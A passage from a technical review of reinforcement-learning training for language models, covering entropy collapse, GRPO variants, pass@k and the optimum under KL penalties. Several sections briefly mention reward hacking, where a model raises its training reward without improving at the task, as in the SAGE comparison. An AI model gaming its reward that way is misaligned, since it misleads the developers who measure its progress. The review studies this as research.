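where Σr is the sum of the rewards of all possible outcomes. In the prime example, A's logit still rises by 0.20, but B's now rises by 0.80. The process settles with A and B at 50% each. In a GRPO group, the method estimates an outcome's probability by its share of the samples. If a group of eight contains three As, one B and four errors, each A gets a scaled reward of 2.67 and the single B gets 8. Each correct outcome therefore receives the same total reward, however many copies of it the policy produced. A floor on the estimated probability keeps very rare outcomes from getting enormous rewards.

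Sinha and colleagues tested the method with Gemma-3 4B Instruct on HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems that each have several valid answers, all known in advance. The score is the share of valid answers that the model produces in repeated sampling.

| Task | GRPO | With inverse-probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

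These are large gains, averaged over five random seeds. The 43.9% is the best result from 15 combinations of group size and floor tried on the causal task; the others ranged from 17.6% to 42.2%. The comparison doesn't include the model's score before training, so it doesn't show whether GRPO narrowed the range of answers or failed to widen it.

The method also requires a rule for when two answers count as different. In a mathematics problem with one final answer, a factoring solution and a substitution solution are the same outcome if the outcome is the final number. All correct answers in the group then get the same scaled reward, and GRPO's normalisation cancels the scaling. Protecting different solution approaches would require a way to tell them apart. Another drawback is that, when rewards are graded, the scaled objective gives outcomes probability in proportion to their reward, so an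 answer worth 0.5 keeps half the probability of an answer worth 1.

### What changed entropy in one set of GRPO runs

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with many variants of GRPO on DAPO-Math-17K, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems. They sampled 64 answers to each test question. The table shows averages over five mathematics benchmarks. "Updates" is the number of times the optimiser changes the parameters per batch of sampled answers.

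| Variant | Entropy | Accuracy (%) | Pass@64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | not given | 20.4 | 68.4 |
| GRPO, 1 update | 0.118 | 44.1 | 74.4 |
| GRPO, 2 updates | 0.023 | 44.8 | 73.2 |
| GRPO, 4 updates | 0.018 | 45.0 | 71.3 |
| Upper clipping threshold 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0 | 73.8 |
| Lower clipping threshold 0.28 | 0.016 | 43.9 | 67.8 |
| Lower clipping threshold 0.12 | 0.047 | 42.2 | 69.4 |
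| No clipping | 0.067 | 45.0 | 72.0 |
| Only advantages ≥ 0 | 0.015 | 42.3 | 67.7 |
| Only advantages ≤ 0 | 0.884 | 42.7 | 73.5 |
| Adaptive entropy bonus | 0.309 | 45.4 | 73.8 |
| Entropy-guided reweighting | 0.187 | 45.7 | 73.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 0.209 | 45.0 | 75.8 |
| KL-Cov | 0.197 | 43.5 | 74.4 |

Among the trained models, entropy varies by a factor of 60, but average accuracy varies by only 3.5 points. Pass@64 varies more than average accuracy, and the two runs with the lowest entropy also have the lowest pass@64.

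Jin and colleagues trace the collapse mainly to tokens with positive advantages. When the policy samples such a token, the update makes it more probable and every alternative less probable. Likely tokens are sampled most often, so this usually concentrates the distribution. A negative advantage has the opposite effect, because the update moves probability from the sampled token to the alternatives. Consistent with this, entropy in their experiment ended at 0.015 when they dropped the tokens with negative advantages and at 0.884 when they dropped those with positive ones. Accuracy fell slightly in both cases.

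Clipping affects entropy because its two limits act on different tokens. With an upper threshold of 0.2, a rare token with a positive advantage stops being reinforced once its probability rises from 1% to 1.2%. A token at 90% can't reach the limit, which would be 108%. The upper limit therefore restricts rare successes in particular. Raising the threshold to 0.28 kept entropy from collapsing and even increased it. The lower limit restricts how far the probability of a token with a negative advantage can fall. Loosening that limit to 0.28 made the collapse worse, while tightening it to 0.12 eased it. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves matching results for random rewards, where answer quality can't explain the change in entropy.

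Repeated updates on the same batch amplify the effect of the clipping settings on entropy. Going from one update to four made entropy fall faster under the default thresholds, while more updates made it rise faster with the higher upper threshold. The extra updates also improved training reward much more than test accuracy, and pass@64 fell, which Jin and colleagues interpret as a sign of overfitting.

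Less varied training data also generally lowered entropy. Jin and colleagues compared randomly chosen subsets with subsets of the same size chosen by clustering to contain more similar problems. The clustered subsets led to lower entropy at every size but one. Yet training on a clustered subset of 616 problems gave scores comparable to those from training on the full 17,000.

### Keeping entropy up

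The simplest entropy bonus adds α times the average token entropy to the training objective. Choosing α is difficult because a small value has no effect and a large one makes entropy rise sharply. The adaptive version that Jin and colleagues tested turns the bonus on only when entropy is below a target. The coefficient grows by a fixed amount at each step below the target and shrinks by the same amount at each step above it.

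They set the target to the model's entropy before training, about 0.37. Entropy dropped sharply at first, then recovered and fluctuated around the target while accuracy kept rising. On the 2024 AIME, accuracy reached 34.0%, compared with 31.4% for GRPO with four updates. This is evidence against a fixed trade-off between entropy and accuracy, since the policy improved without a lasting loss of entropy. It is weaker evidence that more entropy produces better models, because the average gain over the five benchmarks was 0.4 points.

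A bonus based on entropy doesn't necessarily raise entropy. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds an entropy term to each token's advantage, after finding that words connecting reasoning steps, such as "because" and "however", tend to have high entropy. The gradient doesn't flow through this term, so the method rewards tokens sampled where the model is uncertain without directly rewarding uncertainty. In Jin and colleagues' runs, it made the entropy collapse worse, with a final entropy of 0.017, although average accuracy was a respectable 45.5%. The collapse probably worsened because a larger positive advantage raises the sampled token's probability further.

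The paper's own method, entropy-guided reweighting, adjusts the weight of tokens with positive advantages. The weight increases by 0.05 when entropy is above 0.2, up to a maximum of 1, and decreases by 0.05 when entropy is below 0.2. This held entropy near 0.2 and gave the highest average accuracy of the variants compared.

Cui and colleagues instead target the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Clip-Cov ignores the gradients of a small random portion of the high-covariance tokens. KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to the tokens with the highest covariance. verl's *Recipe* (2025), a page by the same team in the verl training library's documentation, reports average scores on Qwen2.5-7B of 38.6% for GRPO, 40.4% for Clip-Cov and 40.6% for KL-Cov. On Qwen2.5-32B, the scores are 45.8%, 50.3% and 52.2%.

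Those gains in average accuracy didn't appear in Jin and colleagues' model, where Clip-Cov matched GRPO with four updates and KL-Cov did worse. But Clip-Cov had the best pass@64. Ignoring the gradients of a few randomly chosen tokens with positive advantages gave about the same accuracy (44.9%) as Clip-Cov, but a lower pass@64 (73.1%). So choosing the right tokens may matter more for variety than for average accuracy.

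Training can still collapse. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2.5-7B trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% to 0.2% accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition problems, within 400 steps. Its answers had grown until they hit the length limit, and only 1.0% still contained a final answer in the required box. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, also reports that Clip-Cov slows collapse but doesn't always prevent it, and that some low-entropy runs were improving.

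### Entropy, scores and token probabilities

Jin and colleagues also measured the Spearman correlation between entropy and test scores during training. This measure compares rankings and runs from −1 to 1.

| Benchmark | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with pass@64 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 0.42 | 0.13 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| MATH500 | 0.09 | 0.46 |
| AMC 2023 | −0.13 | 0.59 |
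| Minerva (mathematics) | −0.15 | 0.57 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | −0.89 | −0.19 |
| IF-Eval (following instructions) | 0.63 | −0.32 |

Entropy has no consistent relationship with accuracy. It correlates positively with pass@64 on all five mathematics benchmarks, which fits the idea that entropy helps repeated attempts more than single ones. The −0.89 correlation for programming is striking because the model trained only on mathematics. It probably reflects two trends over the same period, with programming scores improving as entropy fell, and is weak evidence that low entropy caused the improvement.

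They then compared the average log-probability per token of right and wrong answers. Before training, right answers generally had higher values. After GRPO, both averages rose and the gap between them shrank, so token probabilities became a poorer guide to which answers were right. An entropy coefficient of −0.001, which lowers entropy, strengthened the effect, while coefficients of 0.001 and 0.002 progressively weakened it.

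The general rise in log-probability is nearly the same finding as entropy collapse, because when a policy samples from its own probabilities, its average log-probability per token is essentially its negative entropy. The shrinking gap between right and wrong answers is more informative, since the policy could have become surer of only its right answers. But a per-token average isn't the probability that the answer is correct, and accuracy had also risen, so establishing overconfidence requires another measure, such as the model's stated confidence.

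### New abilities, or old ones made reliable?

If training makes likely successes more likely, it may never add anything the base model couldn't already do. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this by comparing the pass@k of base models and their RLVR-trained versions at many values of k. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at k = 128. When the researchers trained a model themselves, its accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while its pass@256 steadily fell.

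The prime example cannot produce this crossover by itself, because either prime counts as a success and pass@k is the same whichever one the policy gives. The damage has to come from training on some problems changing how the policy answers others. Suppose a policy uses one method 90% of the time and a second method 10% of the time, and some problem can be solved only with the second. The policy will use the second method at least once in 64 attempts about 99.9% of the time. If training on other problems cuts that method's share to 0.1%, the probability drops to about 6%. Yue and colleagues found a pattern of this sort in Qwen2.5-7B on Minerva, where more questions had accuracy near 1 after training and more had accuracy of 0.

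Two other results suggest that the trained models mostly reuse solutions the base model could already produce. The base model solved nearly all the AIME 2024 problems that the trained model solved. It also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers, although that comparison used only two problems. By contrast, distillation, in which a model learns from the written solutions of a stronger one, raised pass@k above the base model's at every k.

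When k is large, some correct answers could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems that the models solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The same crossover appears in programming, where it is very hard to pass a full set of tests by guessing. Yue and colleagues also raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which spreads out its probabilities, until its entropy matched the base model's. The trained model improved slightly, but the base model still did better, so low entropy explains only part of the loss.

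Cui and colleagues accept the ceiling conditionally, arguing that it comes from entropy collapse and isn't an intrinsic limit of reinforcement learning. Jin and colleagues' results further complicate the case for a ceiling. In mathematics, pass@64 rose from 68.4% to 74.4% after GRPO with one update per batch, though over half of that gain comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 questions. With four updates per batch, pass@64 rose on the two AIME sets but fell on the other three mathematics benchmarks. It also fell on average across programming and instruction following in every variant they trained. A crossover is also possible at some k above 64.

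The clearest counterexample is Prakash and Buvanesh's star-graph task, which their model learned only once the training set included easier graphs. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that reinforcement learning can improve reasoning capacity, in this case when the model trains on a curriculum designed around problem difficulty. Yue and colleagues' evidence is about the training recipes they examined, and they suggest that better exploration or multi-turn interaction might go further.

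Part of the disagreement is over what counts as an ability. A softmax policy gives every possible answer some probability, so any model can solve any problem with unlimited attempts. Yue and colleagues acknowledge this and treat 128 to 1,024 attempts as realistic. A model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts on average has an 87% chance of solving it within 1,024. If training raises that model's success rate to 60%, they would say it samples an existing solution more efficiently. Someone who can make only one attempt, and has no checker to pick out the right answer, would reasonably say the model can now do something it couldn't do before.

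### Harmless and harmful losses of entropy

A policy should lose some entropy as it learns, because it stops making varied mistakes. Yu and colleagues separate this from the loss of correct approaches. For complete answers Y and a checker that accepts each answer with probability p, the entropy is exactly

H(Y) = h(p) + (1 − p)·H(Y | wrong) + p·H(Y | correct)

where h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the uncertainty over whether the answer will be right. They divide the last term further, into variation between solution strategies and variation in how the policy writes out the same strategy. Their definition of solution-mode collapse covers only the strategies. It requires training to concentrate the valid solutions on a substantially smaller set of distinct strategies than the initial policy used.

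They measure this with the effective number of strategies, exp(H), where H is the entropy of the strategies among valid correct solutions. Two equally common strategies give a value of 2. If each prime in the prime example counts as a strategy, the initial 80/20 split gives 1.65. When accuracy reaches 96.4%, the split is about 94/6 and the effective number is 1.25, so the policy has kept 76% of its initial variety.

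Total entropy falls from 0.94 to 0.37 over the same period. If the policy had reached the same accuracy with the 80/20 split intact, entropy would still have fallen to 0.64. Slightly more than half of the fall is therefore harmless, and the rest comes from B's shrinking share of the correct answers. Total entropy alone doesn't separate these two effects.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B with six algorithms, including GRPO, DAPO, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, on 8,000 mathematics problems. Wrong answers had higher token entropy than right ones in all 12 comparisons. The difference remained among answers to the same question, and it was statistically clear in 10 of the 12. Keeping entropy high may therefore partly mean preserving uncertainty in failed attempts.

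Every trained model that could be assessed lost some variety in its strategies, retaining between 83.7% and 99.9%. This loss counts as "harmful collapse" only when it coincides with lower pass@k at large k or worse performance on unfamiliar problems. GTPO, an algorithm that drove entropy almost to zero, came closest to this. It raised the 7B model's MATH500 accuracy from 36.0% to 71.0%, but pass@64 fell from 94.8% to 89.6% and the model retained 85.9% of its variety. The 3B model trained with GRPO retained 94.2%, and this loss did no harm as measured by pass@64, which hardly changed, from 92.8% to 93.0%.

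Across algorithms, models that retained more strategies generally had higher pass@64, with rank correlations of 0.81 for the 3B model and 1.00 for the 7B model. These correlations come from only six and five trained models, respectively, each trained with one random seed, and Yu and colleagues call the association exploratory. Another model judged whether the reasoning was valid, and human reviewers audited the sorting of solutions into strategies. Retention didn't predict ordinary accuracy. On the 7B model, DAPO retained slightly less variety than GRPO (88.8% versus 89.6%) but scored higher on MATH500 (77.2% versus 71.8%).

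## What a KL penalty against a reference model permits

In the prime example, training on correctness alone let the probability of 23 grow relative to that of 29, although both answers earned the full reward. Adding a KL penalty makes the training objective favor keeping both. The penalty subtracts β times the reverse KL from the expected reward, so any departure from the reference model's probabilities lowers the objective unless the expected reward rises enough to offset it. Researchers start from the same formula for the best policy under this penalty, but some conclude that the penalty protects rare correct answers and others that it suppresses them.

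### The best policy under the penalty

For a single prompt, the objective is

J(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]

Now take each answer's reference probability, multiply it by exp(r(y)/β), and divide by the total so that the results sum to 1:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Rearranging this gives r(y) = β ln π*(y) − β ln π_ref(y) + β ln Z. Substituting that into the objective cancels the reference terms and leaves

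J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term doesn't depend on the policy. The KL divergence is zero if π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) gives this proof and traces the objective to earlier work on optimal control. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the same problem as approximate Bayesian inference, with the reference model as the prior, the reward as the evidence, and the trained policy as an approximation of the posterior.

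With a 0-or-1 reward, the formula multiplies the reference probability of every correct answer by exp(1/β), leaves that of every wrong answer unchanged, and then normalises. The odds of being correct therefore rise by a factor of exp(1/β). The ratio between the probabilities of any two correct answers stays the same as in the reference model, because both are multiplied by the same factor.

Suppose the reference model gives a correct answer A 9% of the time, another correct answer B 1% of the time, and wrong answers the other 90%. The optimum then depends on β as follows.

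| | Correct answer A | Correct answer B | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 9% | 1% | 90% |
| β = 1 | 20.9% | 2.3% | 76.8% |
| β = 0.5 | 40.6% | 4.5% | 54.9% |
| β = 0.23 | 80.6% | 9.0% | 10.4% |
| β = 0.1 | 90.0% | 10.0% | 0.04% |

B becomes ten times as likely as it was, but it remains less likely than A. Lowering β below 0.1 changes almost nothing, because the wrong answers already have almost no probability. As β approaches zero, the trained model approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed and the probabilities of the remaining answers scaled up.

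The optimal accuracy at a given β depends on how accurate the reference model is. Dymetman calculates that an optimum with 90% accuracy requires a β of 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, and 0.45 if it is right half the time. The coefficients mentioned earlier, 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, are far smaller. If training reached the optimum at 0.04, a model that started at 10% accuracy would almost never be wrong.

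### An optimum that training may never reach

The formula describes the optimal policy, but training may not reach it. Suppose a prompt has only one correct answer, with a reference probability of one in a billion. At β = 0.04, exp(1/β) is about 72 billion, so the odds that the optimal policy answers correctly are about 72 to 1. But if training samples 16 answers per visit to the prompt, the correct one will appear in about one in 60 million visits. Until then, every answer in each group is wrong, so every advantage is zero. The penalty doesn't help, because its gradient is zero while the policy matches the reference model.

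Even at the optimum, a rare correct answer gets substantial probability only if no other correct answer is much more likely under the reference model. If another correct answer has a reference probability of 10%, an answer with a reference probability of one in a billion can never rise above about one in a hundred million, whatever the value of β.

The penalty is also slow to restore a ratio that training has changed. It lowers each answer's reward by β ln[π(y)/π_ref(y)]. In the example above, if the 90% is treated as a single wrong answer, the expected gradient updates without a penalty bring the policy to 90% accuracy, with A at 88.8% and B at 1.2%. A penalty introduced at that point would make B's adjusted reward 2.09β higher than A's. This difference is 0.08 at β = 0.04 and 0.002 at β = 0.001, compared with a difference of 1 between the checker's rewards for right and wrong answers. B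 would also appear in only about 9% of groups of eight.

GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, but it doesn't rescale a KL penalty placed in the loss. Apart from the step size, this is the same as multiplying the penalty coefficient β by the standard deviation. The effective penalty therefore varies between prompts and shrinks as the policy learns to answer each one reliably.

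Training code can also get the gradient of the penalty wrong. It can't sum the KL over every possible text, so it estimates the KL from sampled answers. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compares two estimators, K1, which is ln(π/π_ref) for each sampled token, and K3, which is less noisy. A developer can subtract either from the reward or add it to the loss. Both estimate the KL correctly on average, but of the four combinations, only K1 in the reward also gives the correct gradient for the KL over complete answers.

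GRPO commonly uses the K3 estimator in the loss. Shah and colleagues show that this is equivalent to penalising the forward KL for each token, so the optimum is not the π* above. If each answer in the A and B example were a single token, the forward-KL optimum at β = 0.1 would give wrong answers about 9% of the time instead of 0.04%. The ratio of A to B would still be 9 to 1.

The experiments used RLOO to train Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics, with β from 0.05 to 1. K3 in the reward led to partial or complete collapse at every β tested, and K1 in the loss was often unstable. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both trained stably, with higher accuracy at lower β. At β = 0.05, K1 in the reward gave higher accuracy than K3 in the loss for both models. The relative gain on the mathematics tests was 6.2% for Qwen and 15.9% for Llama, and on college science questions it was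 19.1% for Qwen and 3.7% for Llama. These accuracy scores don't show which combination better preserves variety.

### Why the penalty can preserve variety

A correctness reward alone does not favour keeping B, because a policy that always gives A and one that splits 90/10 between A and B both earn 1. The KL from the reference model is 2.41 for always giving A and 2.30 for the split, so the penalised objective is higher for the split. The argument that the penalty preserves variety relies on this difference and on the tendency of unpenalised training to raise A's probability relative to B's. At 90% accuracy, B has a probability of 9% under the penalised optimum, compared with 1.2% under the unpenalised gradient.

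However, losing B instead of keeping the split lowers the objective by only 0.105β, which is about 0.01 at β = 0.1 and 0.0001 at β = 0.001. The optimum keeps the ratio at any positive β, but when β is very small, the penalty barely discourages losing B.

In *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025) study both sides of this in a setting simple enough to analyse. The model has to write a path through a graph from one node to another, and the reward is 1 for any valid path. They assume that the model chooses the next node based only on its current node and the target.

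The first relevant theorem covers training without a penalty, after the model has stopped choosing invalid steps. In this setting, the expected divergence between an even split over the valid next nodes and the model's own probabilities never decreases. Every sampled path now earns 1, so whichever valid step the model happens to take becomes more likely. The resulting changes to the logits cancel on average, but the divergence is a convex function of the logits, so random movement tends to increase it. The theorem uses the raw reward as the training signal. GRPO would get no update from these all-correct groups, so this part of the result doesn't carry over directly.

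With a penalty of strength λ, Theorem 4.4 gives the stable point. Each next node k has either zero probability or a probability proportional to

q_base(k) exp(p(k)/λ)

where q_base(k) is the base model's probability and p(k) is the chance that the path is valid if the model goes to k. This is the earlier formula applied to one step, with a success rate in place of the reward. That substitution can be harsh on a route the model handles less well. If two nodes are equally likely in the base model, and the trained policy succeeds 90% of the time from one and 50% from the other, the first is 55 times as likely at λ = 0.1. The two would become equally likely again if the policy learned to finish reliably from both.

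Wang and colleagues tested this with a one-layer transformer on a random graph of 100 nodes, after supervised training on random walks. Without a penalty, policy-gradient training reached 100% accuracy on its training pairs, but the number of distinct correct paths in 100 samples kept falling until only one remained for each pair. Test accuracy rose, then fell. With a penalty, the model kept many distinct paths but had lower training accuracy, and a stronger penalty increased both effects. These results fit the theorem well, but a one-layer model on an artificial graph is weak evidence of how large the trade-off is in a real language model.

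*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) makes a weaker version of the argument. It proves that if the reference model gives every action some probability, the penalised optimum does too, and concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse. But that probability could be 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small for the answer ever to be sampled in practice. A softmax policy also gives every action some probability without a penalty.

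### Why it can hold rare answers back

*SAGE* (2026) draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula. It argues that training concentrates on answers that were already likely, "systematically neglecting rare but reward-valid trajectories", because the optimum multiplies the reference probabilities. It proposes changing the reference distribution, but still keeps an anchor to guard against reward hacking.

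The formula supports part of this argument. The optimum preserves the ratio of A's probability to B's under the reference model, so a correct answer that is unlikely under the reference model stays unlikely relative to other correct ones. But the ratio doesn't grow, and B's own probability rises tenfold. In the example, the most likely outputs at the start are wrong, and they lose nearly all their probability. Removing the penalty wouldn't help B catch up, because the unpenalised gradient favours A even more strongly. Sinha and colleagues describe the penalty as opposing collapse but needing careful tuning. They argue that if inverse-probability scaling removes the pressure to collapse, the penalty only has to set how closely the policy follows the reference model.

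The penalty holds a policy back when β is large and the reference model is weak. At β = 0.5, a policy whose reference model is right 60% of the time can reach 92% accuracy at the optimum, while one whose reference model is right 0.1% of the time can reach only 0.7%. Wang and colleagues suggest that this difference explains the conflicting results on KL penalties, since the penalty preserves useful variety in a capable base model but stops a poor one from improving.

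A good reference model for this purpose also has to spread its correct answers over several methods. If it does, a moderate penalty can keep them all in use while accuracy rises. If it relies almost entirely on one working method, the penalty preserves that reliance, and lowering β doesn't change the ratio between working methods at the optimum. During training, a lower β also weakens the pull back towards that ratio if one method starts to take over. So lowering β to encourage exploration lets the policy move further from the reference, but doesn't specifically push it towards the rare method.

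### Is the objective designed to collapse?

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that losing variety is often the correct solution to the problem developers have set. It calls a distribution multimodal if it gives all high-reward answers a high probability. When correct answers earn equal rewards, the optimum fails to meet this definition whenever the reference model strongly prefers some of them to others. The title overstates the result, because the optimum spreads probability evenly across correct answers if the reference model does.

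Unequal rewards cause a different problem. For two answers y₁ and y₂,

ln[π*(y₁)/π*(y₂)] = ln[π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] + [r(y₁) − r(y₂)]/β

so a small β greatly magnifies any difference in reward. With equal reference probabilities, a reward difference of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the better answer is more than 10⁴³ times as likely. In the A and B example, suppose A loses 0.1 for untidy formatting while B still earns 1. A remains ahead at β = 0.1, by 3.3 to 1. The two draw level at about β = 0.046, and at β = 0.001 the optimum almost never gives A. A minor bonus or deduction can therefore decide which method survives, however strongly the reference model preferred the other.

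GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to produce a random integer that was either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the base model preferred. This doesn't show that the optimal policy was collapsed. With equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps the base model's ratio between the two numbers, so it would be collapsed only if the base model almost never produced one of them. Runs that ended on 2 couldn't have reached the optimum, because it never reverses the base model's preference. In at least those runs, a more likely cause is the feedback loop that favours whichever answer is ahead.

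The optimum also can't explain a trained model's pass@k dropping below the base model's, as Yue and colleagues found. The formula raises the odds of a correct answer on every prompt, so at the exact optimum pass@k would be at least as high as the reference model's for every k. The drop has to have another cause, such as training dynamics, parameters shared between prompts, or a different objective.

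Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the reward so that the optimum treats all good answers equally. It picks the good answer z in each batch that the reference model finds most likely. Every other good answer y then gets the reward

r(z) + β[ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)]

At β = 0.1, A's reward stays at 1 and B's rises to 1 + 0.1 × ln 9, or about 1.22. The optimal policy then produces each almost exactly 50% of the time. In many MARA runs on the integer task, the model learned to produce 1 and 2 about equally often while still earning nearly the full reward.

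They also used MARA with a learned reward model to train Qwen3-1.7B on creative questions. The model gave an average of 4.14 distinct kinds of response with MARA and 3.88 with RLOO, with standard errors of about 0.2, so the difference may be noise. A variant with a forward KL penalty reached 4.62. On long mathematical solutions, MARA's bonus may go to an oddly phrased version of the usual method as readily as to a new method, because the reference probability of a complete solution depends heavily on its length and wording.

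### When the model can't represent the ideal distribution

All of this assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over responses. A language model writes one token at a time, so to copy the filtered model it would have to adjust the reference probability of each possible next token according to how likely the reference model was to finish correctly after that token. This is much harder than repeating one memorised correct answer.

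Dymetman argues that this difficulty turns a small β into pressure towards collapse. For two policies π and π′ with accuracies μ and μ′, the difference in the penalised objective is

J(π′) − J(π) = (μ′ − μ) − β[KL(π′‖π_ref) − KL(π‖π_ref)]

As β, the weight on the KL penalty, shrinks, any advantage in accuracy eventually outweighs any difference in KL. In one example, there are five possible answers, three of them correct. One policy is right 93% of the time and divides its correct answers exactly as the reference model does. Another is right 98% of the time but gives a single answer 88% of the time. The objective prefers the second policy when β is below about 0.064. A policy that matched the filtered model, which is the reference model restricted to correct answers, would beat both. If the policy can't match it, a small β favours the more accurate of the imperfect policies, however much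 that policy concentrates on one answer.

Dymetman also trained a tiny model to write three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, which makes nine of the 27 sequences correct. The reference model is right about 35% of the time. The trained policy chooses its last token by looking only at the middle one, so it can't copy the filtered model. Exact gradient ascent gave these results:

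| β | Entropy | Most likely sequences |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.52 | 000 (37%), the rest spread over about 19 sequences |
| 0.2 | 1.10 | 000 (63%), 111 (20%), 222 (14%) |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 000 (97%) |
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 000 (99.3%) |

The filtered model's entropy is about 2.0. Policies of the same restricted kind can get much closer to the filtered model than these do, but they are less accurate. The one with the lowest forward KL from it is right only about 39% of the time.

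The model's limits explain only part of the collapse. This policy can be right every time only if the middle token determines both of its neighbours. That limits it to at most three sequences, so it must give up six of the nine correct ones, but it could still keep 000, 111 and 222. A policy that divided its answers among those three in the reference model's proportions would also be right every time, and it would have a lower KL than one that always wrote 000. It would therefore score higher on the penalised objective at every positive β, so the final collapse to one sequence must come from the path that gradient ascent took.

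Dymetman supports this with a further test in which the last token could depend on both earlier ones. The policy could then represent the filtered model exactly, but it still collapsed when trained from the reference model with a small β. Early in training, the strong pressure towards accuracy concentrated the policy on a single answer before it could get near the filtered model. Starting from the solution for a moderate β greatly reduced the collapse.

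Two explanations of lost variety disagree mainly about how much the model's limits matter. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, attribute the loss to reverse KL, which they describe as "mode-seeking" because it concentrates a model on some likely regions of its target and neglects others. GX-Chen and colleagues had already argued that this common view of reverse KL holds only when the model is too simple for its target. Minimising reverse KL fits a single bell curve to one peak of a two-peaked distribution, but a flexible enough distribution recovers both peaks. A large language model is far more flexible than a bell curve, but it is an open question whether it is flexible enough to track the chance of success through thousands of tokens of reasoning.

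## What happens when the KL penalty is removed, reversed or re-anchored

The optimal policy under a reverse-KL penalty keeps the reference model's probability ratios between correct answers, but a weak penalty does little to hold the policy to those ratios during training. Developers have tried dropping the penalty, replacing the reference with a newer copy of the policy, reversing the direction of the divergence, and altering the reference distribution. Each choice affects rare correct answers, forgetting (where a model loses the ability to solve problems it could solve before), and reward exploitation (where the training reward rises without a matching improvement at the task).

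### Training without the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), an open training recipe that later ones have borrowed from, has no KL term in its objective. *UloRL* (2025) lists the removal among DAPO's changes to GRPO and adopts it. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual argument that models naturally move away from their starting point as they learn to write long chains of thought, so a penalty on distance works against the training. Dropping the penalty also removes the need to run the reference model on every answer.

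They think this argument applies mainly to base models without supervised fine-tuning. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which already wrote coherent chains of thought. Without a KL penalty, its entropy dropped sharply early in training, and a coefficient of only 0.0001 reduced the drop.

*SAGE* compares several ways of handling the KL penalty on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base. After brief fine-tuning to fix the output format, each run used GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems. Runs with a penalty used a coefficient of 0.05. The table shows results averaged over five seeds and three sets of competition problems (AIME 2024 and 2025, AMC 2023, and the hardest level of MATH-500). The last three rows are versions of the SAGE method, which changes the reference distribution.

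| Training | Pass@1 (%) | Pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.7 | 70.8 |
| GRPO, reverse KL | 26.6 | 71.4 |
| GRPO, no KL | 25.8 | 70.1 |
| GRPO, forward KL | 26.5 | 72.7 |
| SAGE, random | 26.7 | 72.2 |
| SAGE, token | 25.2 | 71.8 |
| SAGE, branch | 28.4 | 72.9 |

The run without a KL penalty earned a higher training reward than ordinary GRPO but did slightly worse on both pass@1 and pass@256. *SAGE* describes this as severe reward overfitting and links it to reward hacking. Overfitting seems the better description, because an exact checker leaves little for the model to exploit. The 1.3-point gap in pass@256 is only about 1.6 standard errors if the three benchmarks vary independently, and the gap in pass@1 is well within the noise.

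A second comparison shows no consistent benefit from the penalty. In *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen3 base models on about 12,000 mathematics problems and measured pass@16 on six benchmarks. The table shows the averages, with their method in the "future KL" column.

| Model | Before training | No KL | KL in the loss | Future KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
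| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 36.2 | 49.5 | 50.9 | 52.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 47.5 | 59.1 | 68.3 | 66.6 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base | 55.6 | 64.6 | 61.8 | 72.6 |

The ordinary KL penalty raised pass@16 by nine points for the 4B model and lowered it by almost three for the 30B model. Pass@16 depends on both accuracy and variety, so the table doesn't show which of the two changed.

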